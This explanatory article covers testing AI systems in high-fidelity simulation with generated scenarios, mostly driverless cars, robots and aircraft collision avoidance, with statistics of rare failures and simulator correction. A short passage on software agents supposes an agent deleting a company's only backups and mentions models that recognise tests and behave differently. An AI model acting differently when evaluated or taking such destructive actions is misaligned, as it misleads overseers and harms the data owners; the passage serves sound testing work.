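# Testing AI Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation with AI-Generated Scenarios

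## What the method is and why testers use it

Simulation-based testing with AI-generated scenarios lets testers examine an AI system in situations that they cannot safely or affordably arrange in the real world. Testers connect the system to software that imitates its working environment, and an algorithm or generative model determines what happens there. Researchers and safety assessors widely use simulation to test driverless cars. Engineers also use it to test aircraft, robots and software agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file system or an e-mail account.

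An accident in Santa Monica, California, illustrates the kind of situation testers have in mind. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi struck a child who ran across a street near an elementary school from behind a double-parked SUV. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which says that it was drop-off time, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo, the taxi's operator, says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the taxi was travelling at about 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at contact.

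A tester may want to know how the next version of the driving software would handle the same street, but can't send a real child into the road to find out. Waiting for it to happen again is also impractical because such events are rare. According to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, this was only the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

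A test track with a dummy removes the danger to the child, but it covers few situations. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, runs such a test on the emergency braking of ordinary cars with drivers. Under its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy moves out from behind two parked vehicles at 5 km/h while the car approaches at one of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The timing also varies, so that a car that didn't brake would hit the dummy with one of three points across the car's front. That makes eighteen combinations by day and eighteen by night, and Euro NCAP normally picks five from each set at random. The street in Santa Monica had many bystanders and other vehicles, but a laboratory runs these tests on a dry track, in light wind, with no bystanders or other traffic near enough to disturb the sensors.

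Some track tests are too risky even with dummies. Euro NCAP's laboratories do not run head-on collisions between two cars, because the moving platforms that carry the target are limited and the tests would put staff and equipment at risk. Manufacturers who claim good performance in these collisions must send in simulation results or data from their own tracks.

### A statement of the method from defence testing

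Military testers have the same difficulty with costly and dangerous conditions. *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation*, a June 2025 workshop paper by Freeman, Robert and Wojton, briefly describes the method. The paper, which the Pentagon's office for operational testing supported, proposes pairing high-fidelity simulations of a system's operating environment with AI scenario generation. Testers could then examine the system in "conditions that may be too costly or dangerous to reproduce live".

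One of their reasons is that operational tests, which put a system through realistic conditions of use, are expensive and laborious to design and run. Another is that a generative model could write the detailed conditions early in development from a broad statement of the test's purpose, including unusual cases that a human author might overlook. They also recommend Monte Carlo testing, in which testers run thousands of randomised scenarios to see how the outcomes vary and to catch rare failures.

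Freeman and two colleagues report no experiment, and they write that testers still have to develop frameworks for fitting AI-generated material into test plans. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes reports, produced their first draft from the transcript of a webinar. The three then revised it thoroughly and took responsibility for its accuracy. The paper is best read as a proposal from people who know defence testing. Evidence on whether the method works has to come from elsewhere, mostly from research on vehicles, robots and language models.

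### One test, step by step

The *system under test* is the AI system whose behaviour the test is meant to reveal. In the Santa Monica street example, it is the driving software.

A test begins with a *scenario*, which is the starting situation and the events and actors that the system will meet. For the child, it includes the road layout, the position of the parked SUV, the taxi's speed, and when and in which direction the child starts to run. Small details matter, such as where the child entered the road. Police said this was outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, as reported in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). People can write scenarios by hand, as in WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, which turns many of the track tests into simulator files. Each file has a base that sets the map and location, and users combine that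 base with separate parts for the car at different speeds and for the pedestrians, cyclists or other vehicles.

A *scenario generator* is an algorithm or AI model that creates test scenarios in place of a human author. A simple generator might change only the numbers in a scenario, such as by moving the SUV half a metre or delaying the child by a fifth of a second. A more complex one could add a second child who follows the first.

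The *simulator* is software, sometimes with physical parts, that stands in for the working environment. It loads the scenario and computes what the car's sensors would register in the first instant. The driving software receives those readings and returns steering and braking commands. The simulator applies the commands to its model of the car, moves the child, and computes the next set of readings. This cycle repeats many times per simulated second.

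This is a *closed-loop test*, meaning that the system's actions change what it observes next. Testers can instead replay a recorded drive, but the recording doesn't change in response to the software's actions. If the software brakes harder than the original car did, the SUV keeps approaching at the old speed. Replay can therefore show whether the software notices the child, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

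The *verdict*, the judgement of whether the run passed or failed, comes last. The simplest kind is a rule. In the child test, Euro NCAP grades the car by its speed at impact, in colour bands that run from green, for no contact, to red. But people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the right rule. Waymo argued that its taxi did well because the company's own model estimated a fully attentive human driver's impact speed in the same situation at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi showed appropriate caution to begin with, so close to a school at drop-off time. In a simulated test, someone would have to choose between those standards before the first run. Where no rule is adequate, a person or a *grader model*, an AI model that judges records of other systems' behaviour, can decide from the record of the run.

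### Writing the scenario and generating the world

AI can generate the scenario or the surroundings in such a test, and the phrase "AI-generated simulation" can refer to either. A scenario generator specifies an event, such as a child running out from behind the SUV. A conventional simulator, which engineers build from maps, three-dimensional models and equations of motion, can then compute everything that follows. For the surroundings, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes AI systems that turn simulated pictures into realistic ones or rebuild a real street from recordings and render it from new viewpoints. AI does the most in a *world model*, a learned model that generates the environment, for instance as video, in response to what the system under test does.

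Errors in a generated world are harder to find than errors in a generated scenario. A poor scenario generator proposes situations that never happen or misses ones that do, but a tester can often spot an absurd scenario by reading it, and the simulator's physics still governs the result. An error in a generated world can change the result itself. If the child fades from the video for a few frames as the car approaches, the software may fail to brake because of the faulty video rather than a flaw in the software. Training the generator on real footage does not guarantee accurate video. Lambertenghi and colleagues classify sensor data from a learned generator as synthetic even when the generator learned the data's appearance from real measurements.

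### Which parts of a test are real

A test can combine simulated and physical parts, and engineers name the usual combinations after whatever is "in the loop" with the simulated surroundings. The descriptions below follow Lambertenghi and colleagues.

| Type of test | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is a computational model | The whole test |
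| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The car, its sensors and the surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the control computer that goes into the car | The signals that reach the hardware, or the environment behind them |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings |
| Mixed reality | Physical equipment, often a vehicle at a real site | Added actors or stimuli, such as a virtual pedestrian |

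Hardware-in-the-loop testing is much older than AI-generated scenarios. To test an anti-lock braking controller, for example, engineers wire the real controller to a computer that imitates the wheel sensors' electrical signals and models the hydraulics, tyres and road. The controller's commands feed back into the model. Aircraft engineers test flight controls in much the same way before a test pilot flies with them, because a design error could cause a crash.

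In a vehicle-in-the-loop version of the child test, a real car drives along an empty track and brakes for a simulated child. Because the tyres and brakes are real, the stopping distance is real too. But if the simulation sends its data straight to the software that determines when to brake, the test doesn't show whether the camera would have detected a child beside a dark SUV.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not specify which components are real. They record six components separately for every study: the road and conditions, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the physical movement of the vehicle, and the control computer with its software. Two tests both called "vehicle-in-the-loop" may therefore support quite different conclusions.

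### Fidelity and the reality gap

*Fidelity* is how accurately a simulator reproduces chosen properties of the real environment. *Realism* is a looser term for general resemblance to real scenes or behaviour. A simulator can render a realistic-looking street but make the car's brakes more effective than they are in reality. The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the corresponding real one.

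A gap between simulation and reality can mislead a tester in two ways. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the car stops before hitting a simulated child when it would have hit a real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this *false confidence*, where the simulation hides a failure that would occur in reality. A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality. For example, the software might swerve because the simulator draws shadows badly, and engineers then spend weeks repairing a defect in the simulator.

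False confidence is usually the harder of the two to discover. A tester who finds a failure has something specific to investigate and can often try to reproduce it on a track with a dummy. But there may be thousands of passes, and nothing in the record distinguishes the mistaken ones.

Some simulators give different results when testers run the same scenario twice. This variation makes the reality gap harder to measure, although it is not part of the gap. Results from physical tests also vary. Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h when it checks a manufacturer's predicted impact speed, because results can differ between laboratories, in-house tests and simulations.

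A simulator can have high fidelity only for particular tests, because each test depends on some properties of the world and not on others. For example, a Euro NCAP (2024) draft on virtual testing defines a condition called "perfect perception", in which the simulated car receives every object as certain to exist, as soon as the object would come within an idealised field of view of the sensors. The car never mistakes a child for a litter bin. A simulator like this is suitable for testing planning, meaning what the car does once it has located the child, but it can't test the camera because it assumes that the camera has already detected the child correctly.

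The current protocol limits simulation in nearly the same way. Manufacturers may use it to predict how their cars will perform when the dummy runs a little faster, starts closer or crosses at an angle. For rain, fog, low sun or a target with an unusual appearance, Euro NCAP requires data from real driving. It also requires checks on the simulations it accepts. Under its March 2025 procedure, manufacturers first had to compare their simulation with physical tests, and Euro NCAP then ran a random selection of the predicted cases on a track (Euro NCAP, 2025).

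Studies of the gap often don't make that comparison. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% of the studies in their review tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic scenes or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one of the things that might differ: the sensor data, the driving behaviour, the motion of the vehicle and the safety outcome. A more lifelike picture of a child makes the simulation more realistic, but researchers still have to test whether it brings the simulated verdict closer to the real one.

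### The counterpart for software agents

The same reasoning applies to software agents. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent that looks after its servers would delete the only backups when someone asks it to free disk space. A live trial could destroy the company's data, and this situation may come up only once in several years.

The simulator here is a replica of a workplace. It may hold copies of files, stand-ins for tools such as e-mail or payments, and a network of virtual machines in place of the company's own. Scripts or language models can play the colleagues. The scenario consists of the instruction, the state of the files, and perhaps a message partway through from a colleague who mentions that the other backup failed last night. The loop is closed if the agent's actions have lasting effects, so that a file it deletes is missing the next time it looks. The verdict can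 come from a rule that checks whether the backups survived, and from a person or grader model that reads through what the agent wrote and did.

Tests of AI agents can also use real or simulated parts. Testers can install real database software on an isolated machine and fill it with invented records, or they can use a *tool simulator*, a language model that makes up the responses of the agent's tools. A tool simulator is quicker to set up for a new tool, but its responses may be wrong. If it reports that the delete command succeeded when a real server would have rejected it, the tester records a disaster that could not have happened. If it rejects a command that a real server would have carried out, a dangerous agent may pass the test.

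A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. The reality gap then comes partly from the model itself, and it can persist even when every file and reply matches the real workplace.

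## The statistics of rare failures and imperfect simulators

Even a long run of live trials without a failure only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a car completes n trips without failing. If its true failure rate is r per trip, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance drops to 5%, because a car with any higher rate would complete n trips without failing less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the strongest claim we can make with 95% confidence is that the car fails on at most about 3 trips in 1,000.

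Even that claim holds only if the trips are independent of each other and typical of how people will use the car, and if the car stays the same throughout. Software changes can require new evidence, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, so a developer who frequently updates the driving software may have to restart the count.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined whether test driving could demonstrate that autonomous vehicles are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to do this.

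That is the easiest version of the task, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the fleet's death rate were about the same as the human one, measuring it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock estimate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

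Measuring the rate of more common events takes much less driving. For reported crashes of any kind, 1.6 million miles without one are enough to show that a vehicle matches the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods, including simulation, for deaths and injuries, but they expected some uncertainty to remain even with those methods.

Simulated miles are cheap, but the 3/n rule applies to them too. If a tester runs 10,000 simulated trips that match the mix of conditions on the road, and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 in 10,000. The thousands of randomised scenarios that Freeman and colleagues recommend would probably miss a fatal fault that appeared once in a million trips. To measure such a fault, testers need to simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road.

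### Importance sampling

The *operating distribution* is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose a driverless car meets a dangerous cut-in, where another driver swerves into the lane just ahead of it, in 1 of every 100,000 trips. If the car fails in 10% of these cut-ins and never fails otherwise, its failure rate is one in a million trips. A thousand simulated trips drawn from the operating distribution would have about a 1% chance of including a cut-in.

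With *importance sampling*, the tester uses a scenario generator that produces cut-ins far more often and then corrects for having done so. Write p(x) for the probability of scenario x in the operating distribution and q(x) for its probability under the generator. Let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it passes. The tester draws scenarios from q, runs them, and averages

f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

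over all the runs. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the scenario. If the generator produces a scenario a thousand times too often, each failure in it counts for a thousandth as much. On average the result equals the true failure rate, because the q in the weight cancels the q with which the generator drew the scenario. This works only if the generator can produce every situation in which the car might fail.

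Now suppose that half of 1,000 runs contain a cut-in. Each of these 500 runs has a weight of 0.00001 divided by 0.5, or 0.00002, and about 50 of them fail. Adding up 50 failures at 0.00002 each and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.000001, the correct rate of one in a million.

The precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. With 50 expected failures and a 5% chance of failure per run, the relative standard error (the typical random error as a share of the estimate) is √(0.95/50), or about 14%. With plain sampling, the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so reaching the same 14% would take about 53 failures. At one failure per million trips, that means about 53 million runs.

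The savings depend on choosing a good generator. In theory, the best one would draw only scenarios in which the car fails, in proportion to how often each occurs. Every run would then give the same weighted result, so there would be no random error. But to build this generator, testers would already have to know where the car fails and how often. They instead guess using a *surrogate model*, a simpler stand-in for the car, and concentrate on scenarios that are hard for the stand-in. Dense reinforcement learning, which the next section covers, trains the surrounding traffic to create such scenarios.

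A surrogate can differ a lot from the car under test, so *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes relying on a single surrogate as very risky. The weights still keep the estimate right on average, but the random error can be large if the real car fails in scenarios the generator rarely produces. The paper proposes mixing generators built on several surrogates, with a statistical adjustment that limits the error from the poor ones.

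The cut-in example has the same weakness. It assumes that the car never fails on ordinary trips, and the 500 ordinary runs barely test this assumption. By the 3/n rule, 500 runs without a failure show only that the car fails on fewer than 0.6% of ordinary trips. If the car failed on one ordinary trip in a million, the true failure rate would double, but the 500 runs would almost certainly include no such failure, and the tester would still report an error of 14%. If one ordinary run did fail, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate from one in a million to about 2 in 1,000.

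### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Two numbers in the example come from outside the test's random sampling. The frequency of cut-ins comes from road data, and the 10% failure rate depends on the simulator. If either number is wrong, the estimate is wrong too.

| What is true on the road | True failures per million trips | Failures per million that the test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are right | 1 | 1 |
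| Cut-ins are three times as common | 3 | 1 |
| The real car fails in 20% of cut-ins | 2 | 1 |
| Both of these errors at once | 6 | 1 |

Running more scenarios can make the tester more confident in a wrong answer. After 100,000 runs, the relative standard error is down to about 1.4%, and the tester would report a rate between roughly 0.97 and 1.03 per million, even if the true rate is 3.

An error in the frequency of cut-ins is the easier of the two to repair. If better road data shows that cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the tester can triple the weights without running anything again. But importance sampling still depends on real driving to collect that data. Estimating the frequency to within the same 14% takes about 53 recorded cut-ins, or about 5.3 million trips. That is a tenth of the trips plain sampling required, and human drivers can make them because the trips only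 have to record what other traffic does.

Earlier work used importance sampling to put statistical bounds on the safety of self-driving software. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note that testers struggle to model the real distribution of environments, and that the resulting guarantees can be biased.

The 10% figure is harder to check because the simulated runs don't show whether the real car would have failed in the same cut-ins. Running the cut-ins in a second simulator helps only a little. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulators gave results for the same driver-assistance system that differed from each other and from reality. If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but two simulators with the same unrealistic tyres could agree and both be wrong.

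### Scenarios written by a language model

Importance sampling requires the ratio p/q for every scenario that ends in a failure. A tester who uses a simple generator knows q because they set it. For instance, if the generator picks the other car's speed uniformly between 20 and 40 mph, the probability of any speed range is easy to calculate.

When a language model writes the scenarios, the ratio is usually unknown. The model assigns a probability to each text it produces, but the same cut-in can be worded in countless ways, and the probability of the event is the sum over all of them. Testers also tend to reword the prompt, discard scenarios that won't run and ask for harder ones, all of which change q. The operating frequency p is often unknown too, because nobody has counted how often, for example, a cyclist carrying a mattress turns left in front of a bus.

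Suppose a language model writes 1,000 cut-in scenarios and the car fails in 300 of them. Those failures may be very useful for fixing the software, but the 30% is not an estimate of how often the car fails in real cut-ins. The model may have written tighter cut-ins than drivers usually make, perhaps because the prompt asked for dangerous ones. If so, multiplying 30% by the real frequency of cut-ins would give too high a failure rate.

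One workaround is to have the language model suggest only a kind of event, such as a cut-in by a vehicle with a trailer. The tester looks up in driving records how often such events occur, and with what speeds and gaps, and a conventional generator samples from those figures. This restores a known p and q, but only for events that appear in the records often enough to estimate them. There may be no records at all for the strangest scenarios, where a language model adds the most.

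### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A tester who doesn't trust the simulator's 10% can run some of the same scenarios for real and measure how far off the simulator is. Let Y be the result of a live trial, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let S be the simulated result for the same scenario. The tester runs n scenarios both ways and a much larger number, N, in simulation only. The corrected estimate is

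(average of S over the N simulated runs) + (average of Y − S over the n matched trials).

If the simulator is too lenient, the first average is too low, and the second corrects for this. The estimate's expected value is E[S] + (E[Y] − E[S]) = E[Y], the real failure rate. The estimate is therefore right on average however biased the simulator is, provided that both sets of scenarios come from the same distribution.

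The bias is gone, but the random error depends on how good the simulator is. Since the two sets of runs are separate, their variances add up:

variance of the corrected estimate = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n.

With live trials alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. Simulated runs take few resources, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The correction then saves live trials only if the gap between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do, that is, if Var(Y − S) < Var(Y). Because Var(Y − S) = Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2Cov(Y, S), this requires the covariance to be more than half of Var(S). When real and simulated results are equally variable, their correlation must be above 0.5.

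Suppose a tester stages 200 cut-ins with a real car and repeats each one in the simulator. The real car fails 40 times, and the simulated car fails in 20 of those same 40 cut-ins and no others. The average difference is 20 out of 200, so the tester raises the simulated failure rate from 10% to 20%. The variance of the difference is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, while the variance of the real results is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. With 10,000 extra simulated cut-ins, the 200 pairs give about the same precision as 350 live trials without a simulator.

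If the simulator also failed in 10% of cut-ins, but its failures were unrelated to the real ones, the variance of the difference would be 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The tester would then do better to ignore the simulator and average the 200 live results. Even a simulator with exactly the right failure rate doesn't help here if it fails in the wrong cases.

A refinement protects against this. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply every simulated result by a factor β before using it. This is the method of *control variates*, an old technique for reducing random error with the help of a related quantity. The variance of the estimate is a quadratic function of β, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best value, which is N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, S)/Var(S). Putting this back into the formula gives

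variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If the correlation is zero, β is zero as well and the tester is left with the live trials. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25% and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%. There is also a ceiling: even a perfect simulator makes each simulated run worth one live trial and no more.

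### Results on cars and robots

The correction has worked best on ordinary driving. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, had recordings of real drives through 138 intersection scenes. An internal simulator rebuilt each scene from its recording and ran the same driving software in it. The team added 781 simulated scenes with no matching real drive and estimated how close the car came to another vehicle on average. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate was 82.9% lower than with the real drives alone. The team calculates that reaching the same precision without the simulator would have required 807 real scenes. By the formula above, the 138 pairs and 781 extra runs could be equivalent to at most 919 real scenes.

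The simulator had an advantage here because it rebuilt scenes that the same software had already driven through. The measure was also an average distance, to which every drive contributes a value, whereas a crash is a yes-or-no event that might not occur in any of the 138 drives.

Luo and colleagues' experiment with a four-legged robot went much less well. They commanded the robot to walk at various speeds and measured how closely it followed the command in 200 real trials, each with a simulated counterpart. The correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the correction reduced the variance by less than 1%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 live trials with this model would give as precise an estimate as 200 live trials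 alone. But the 50 training pairs also required live trials, so the total is 195, a saving of only five. They suggest that testers could instead train the model on data from related tests, which would leave all the pairs free for the estimate.

Badithela and colleagues tested a similar correction on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. In each analysis, they combined 60 matched results with up to 700 or about 2,100 additional simulated ones.

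The robot's software made random choices, so the researchers matched the trials by using the same random seed in the real and simulated versions. They also ran each simulated attempt from 20 starting points within a 2 cm square around the real starting point and averaged the scores, because a single simulated run predicted a single real run poorly.

Their results follow the correlation closely:

| Software and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Live trials saved |
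|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a single task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose model, the three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

In the last case the robot did well with nearly all the objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A simulator that can tell hard conditions from easy ones may therefore be useless for comparing the easy ones. Badithela and colleagues also tried up to 50,000 simulated runs, but their main method stopped improving within 5,000 because the 60 real trials limited how precisely they could estimate the gap.

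They also criticise how Luo and colleagues calculate the margin of error. That calculation uses a variance estimated from the pairs, and with few pairs the estimate can be too low, which would lead a tester to report too narrow a range. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one simulator as "reality", so that they could work out the true answer from a large number of runs. As they added simulated samples, the ranges from the control-variate method could contain the true answer less often than they should. Their own method gives ranges that are valid for small samples, which probably explains part of the smaller savings.

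Matched trials are sometimes impossible to arrange, for instance when nobody recorded the exact position of the objects. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matched simulation with a learned model that predicts the real result from a description of the scenario. The model can learn from almost any related data, such as simulated runs, tests in another country or results from older versions of the software. The estimate is the model's average prediction over many real scenarios plus its average prediction error on the live trials, which removes the bias as before.

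In one test, researchers treated Germany as a new market for driving software trained in the United States, and the American results helped reduce the variance of the German estimate by 15–20%. In another, a real robot arm stacked blocks 100 times, and the researchers combined the results with 5,000 simulated attempts and 200 photographs of block arrangements that the robot never tried to stack. The variance fell in every version they ran. Their largest reduction, 38.4%, came from using test results from five earlier versions of a driving program to assess the latest one. But in that experiment a closed-loop simulation was used in place of real driving, so it doesn't show how much live driving the method would save.

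### The need for live trials in dangerous conditions

The correction requires live tests of the same situations that testers simulated because they couldn't stage them safely. In the cut-in example, the tester needed 200 live cut-ins, and the real car failed in 40 of them, which means 40 collisions if a failure is a collision. Waiting for 200 dangerous cut-ins to happen on public roads instead would take about 20 million trips.

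Matching ordinary trips instead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the car passes 1,000 ordinary trips on the road and the same 1,000 in simulation. The measured gap and its variance are both zero, but by the 3/n rule, the road and simulated results could still disagree on up to 3 trips in 1,000. That is 3,000 times the failure rate the tester wants to measure, and the trips provide no information about how the simulator handles a cut-in.

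Luo and colleagues require every scenario in the final estimate, whether or not it has a live result, to come from the conditions in which the system will be used. Data from elsewhere can be used only to improve the predictions. They leave *tail risk*, the risk of rare and severe outcomes, to future work, as does the *Sim2Val* paper. The earlier of the two papers adds that testers in practice collect too many interesting or safety-critical scenes, and suggests treating this as a form of importance sampling. A tester could then correct the simulator's results for cut-ins and weight them by how often cut-ins occur, but would still need live cut-ins and an accurate estimate of how common they are.

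Testers can stage a milder version. They can have a soft dummy car cut in at low speed on a test track and measure the gap there. Using that measurement to correct the result for a cut-in at motorway speed assumes that the gap stays the same as speed increases. Engineers may have good reasons to believe this about the brakes, for example, if they have measured braking distances at both speeds. But then the conclusion depends on their knowledge of brakes, and the margin of error from the paired trials doesn't account for the possibility that they are wrong. A later section reports how large the gap was when researchers measured it on physical machines.

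### Combining several levels of fidelity

Testers often have more than one simulator. A simple one might treat cars as moving rectangles and run thousands of scenarios a minute, while a detailed one computes camera images and tyre forces and takes far longer. The paired correction extends naturally to a chain of them:

real rate = simple simulator's rate + (detailed − simple) + (real − detailed).

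The tester estimates each difference from matched runs at the two levels, using more runs where each one costs less. Suppose the car fails in 6% of cut-ins in the simple simulator, 10% in the detailed one and 20% in live trials, and every cut-in that causes a failure at one level also causes one at the next. With 100,000 simple runs, 5,000 matched pairs of simple and detailed runs, and 200 matched pairs of detailed and live runs, the estimate is 6 + 4 + 10 = 20%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The 200 live trials account for about 98% of the variance. The simple simulator saves a lot of computing but hardly reduces the need for live trials.

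Researchers have also combined simulators of different fidelity to find failures. *Exploring the role of simulator fidelity in the safety validation* (Baheri, 2023) summarises work in which a search algorithm used a low-fidelity simulator to find areas where failures seemed likely and a high-fidelity one to check them. The method relied on a correlation between the two simulators in how close the system came to breaking a safety rule. In three case studies, it reduced computation by up to 24%. Adding a medium-fidelity simulator helped further, but how much depended on how closely it resembled the other two.

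The algorithm used the low-fidelity simulator more when it needed much less compute than the high-fidelity one, and the failures it found could then be less reliable. Baheri also describes a method that adjusts the low-fidelity simulator until its failures resemble those in the high-fidelity one. Both methods treat the high-fidelity simulator as the standard. If that simulator gives the car more grip than it has in reality, adjusting the low-fidelity one to match will copy the mistake. Neither method estimates how often the system fails in the real world.

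Military testers have a further difficulty, because the evidence at each level often belongs to a different organisation. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (ITEA Journal, 2024), Seif, Sonanis and colleagues describe how contractors test a system first and government testers take over later, often without access to the contractor's data. They propose treating all the simulations and tests from a system's development as one "body of evidence". Developers would share summaries of their test data and document the fidelity of each model and the conditions of each test. Testers would then work out how the models relate to each other, combine tests done with and without access to the system's internals, and develop ways of calculating a joint result.

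Their example is software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. They varied the fidelity by blurring the video and by flying both a cheap drone and a better one, and they compared footage from a video game with footage from a real battlefield. A map of the errors showed that the software mostly missed targets near the edge of the picture. A contractor could share this kind of summary without giving away its data, and a government tester could use it to decide where to place targets in a live trial.

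Seif and colleagues offer no formula for combining the evidence. They point to Bayesian methods, which update a probability as new results come in, and to work in materials science that links models at different physical scales. They say that someone still has to adapt such methods to AI systems. The paired correction could fill part of that gap, but only where testers ran the same scenarios at neighbouring levels. If the contractor simulated one set of situations and the government tested another, they have no matched results from which to calculate a difference.

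## Experiments that search a simulator for failures

Importance sampling works best when a tester already has a rough idea of where the system under test fails, and a search algorithm can provide one. The algorithm runs a scenario, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next scenario. Searching this way helps most when each run is slow. A detailed driving simulator can take several minutes to run one scenario, so a tester may be able to run only about a hundred in a night.

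As with scenarios from a language model, the share of runs that fail does not measure how often the system would fail in ordinary use, because the algorithm is designed to pick dangerous scenarios.

### Adaptive stress testing of aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for failures in ACAS X prototypes. The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled software, so the researchers could run them but not inspect their internal workings.

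The team counted a *near mid-air collision* as a failure, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They treated each encounter as a sequence of up to 50 decisions, one per second. At each step, the search algorithm chose how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction from ACAS X. These choices are called *disturbances*.

A search that looks only for collisions would soon find a pilot who dives into another aircraft at the last moment, which no warning system could prevent. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely route to a failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward:

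reward at each step = log p(x | s)

reward at the end = R after a near collision, or −d otherwise

Here p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x when the aircraft are in state s, according to a statistical model of how pilots fly. R is a fixed bonus, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The penalty −d is smaller for a miss by 600 feet than for a miss by 6,000, which guides the algorithm toward closer encounters.

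The rewards use logarithms because the step likelihoods multiply to give the likelihood of the whole sequence, so their logs add up to the log of that likelihood. If R is large enough, any failure scores higher than any miss, and the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one. For example, suppose the pilot model gives a gentle turn a probability of 0.1 and a steep dive a probability of 0.001. The dive adds log 0.001, or −6.9, to the total reward, and three gentle turns add 3 × log 0.1, which is also −6.9. Other things being equal, a failure that needs two gentle turns would score higher than one that needs a dive.

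At each step, the algorithm chooses a seed, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the pilot model. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm doesn't set the disturbances directly because the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots made it too complicated to control everything explicitly. Using the same seeds again reproduces the encounter exactly.

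To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried. At each point on the tree, it picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed that seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the algorithm tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials, so the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. When it reaches a new point, it completes the run with random seeds and updates the averages.

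In one of the encounters it found, two aircraft approach while turning towards each other, which shortens the time before they meet. ACAS X instructs the pilot of aircraft 1 to climb, but the simulated pilot takes five seconds to respond. During those seconds the aircraft cross in altitude, so aircraft 1 begins its climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X then reverses its instruction. The pilot needs another three seconds to react, and the near collision happens 36 seconds into the encounter.

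The likelihood of this sequence under the pilot model was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is a probability density, so testers can use it to compare encounters but not as the chance that this one will occur. The result also depends on the simulator's assumptions that sensors have no noise and that every pilot obeys perfectly after a fixed delay.

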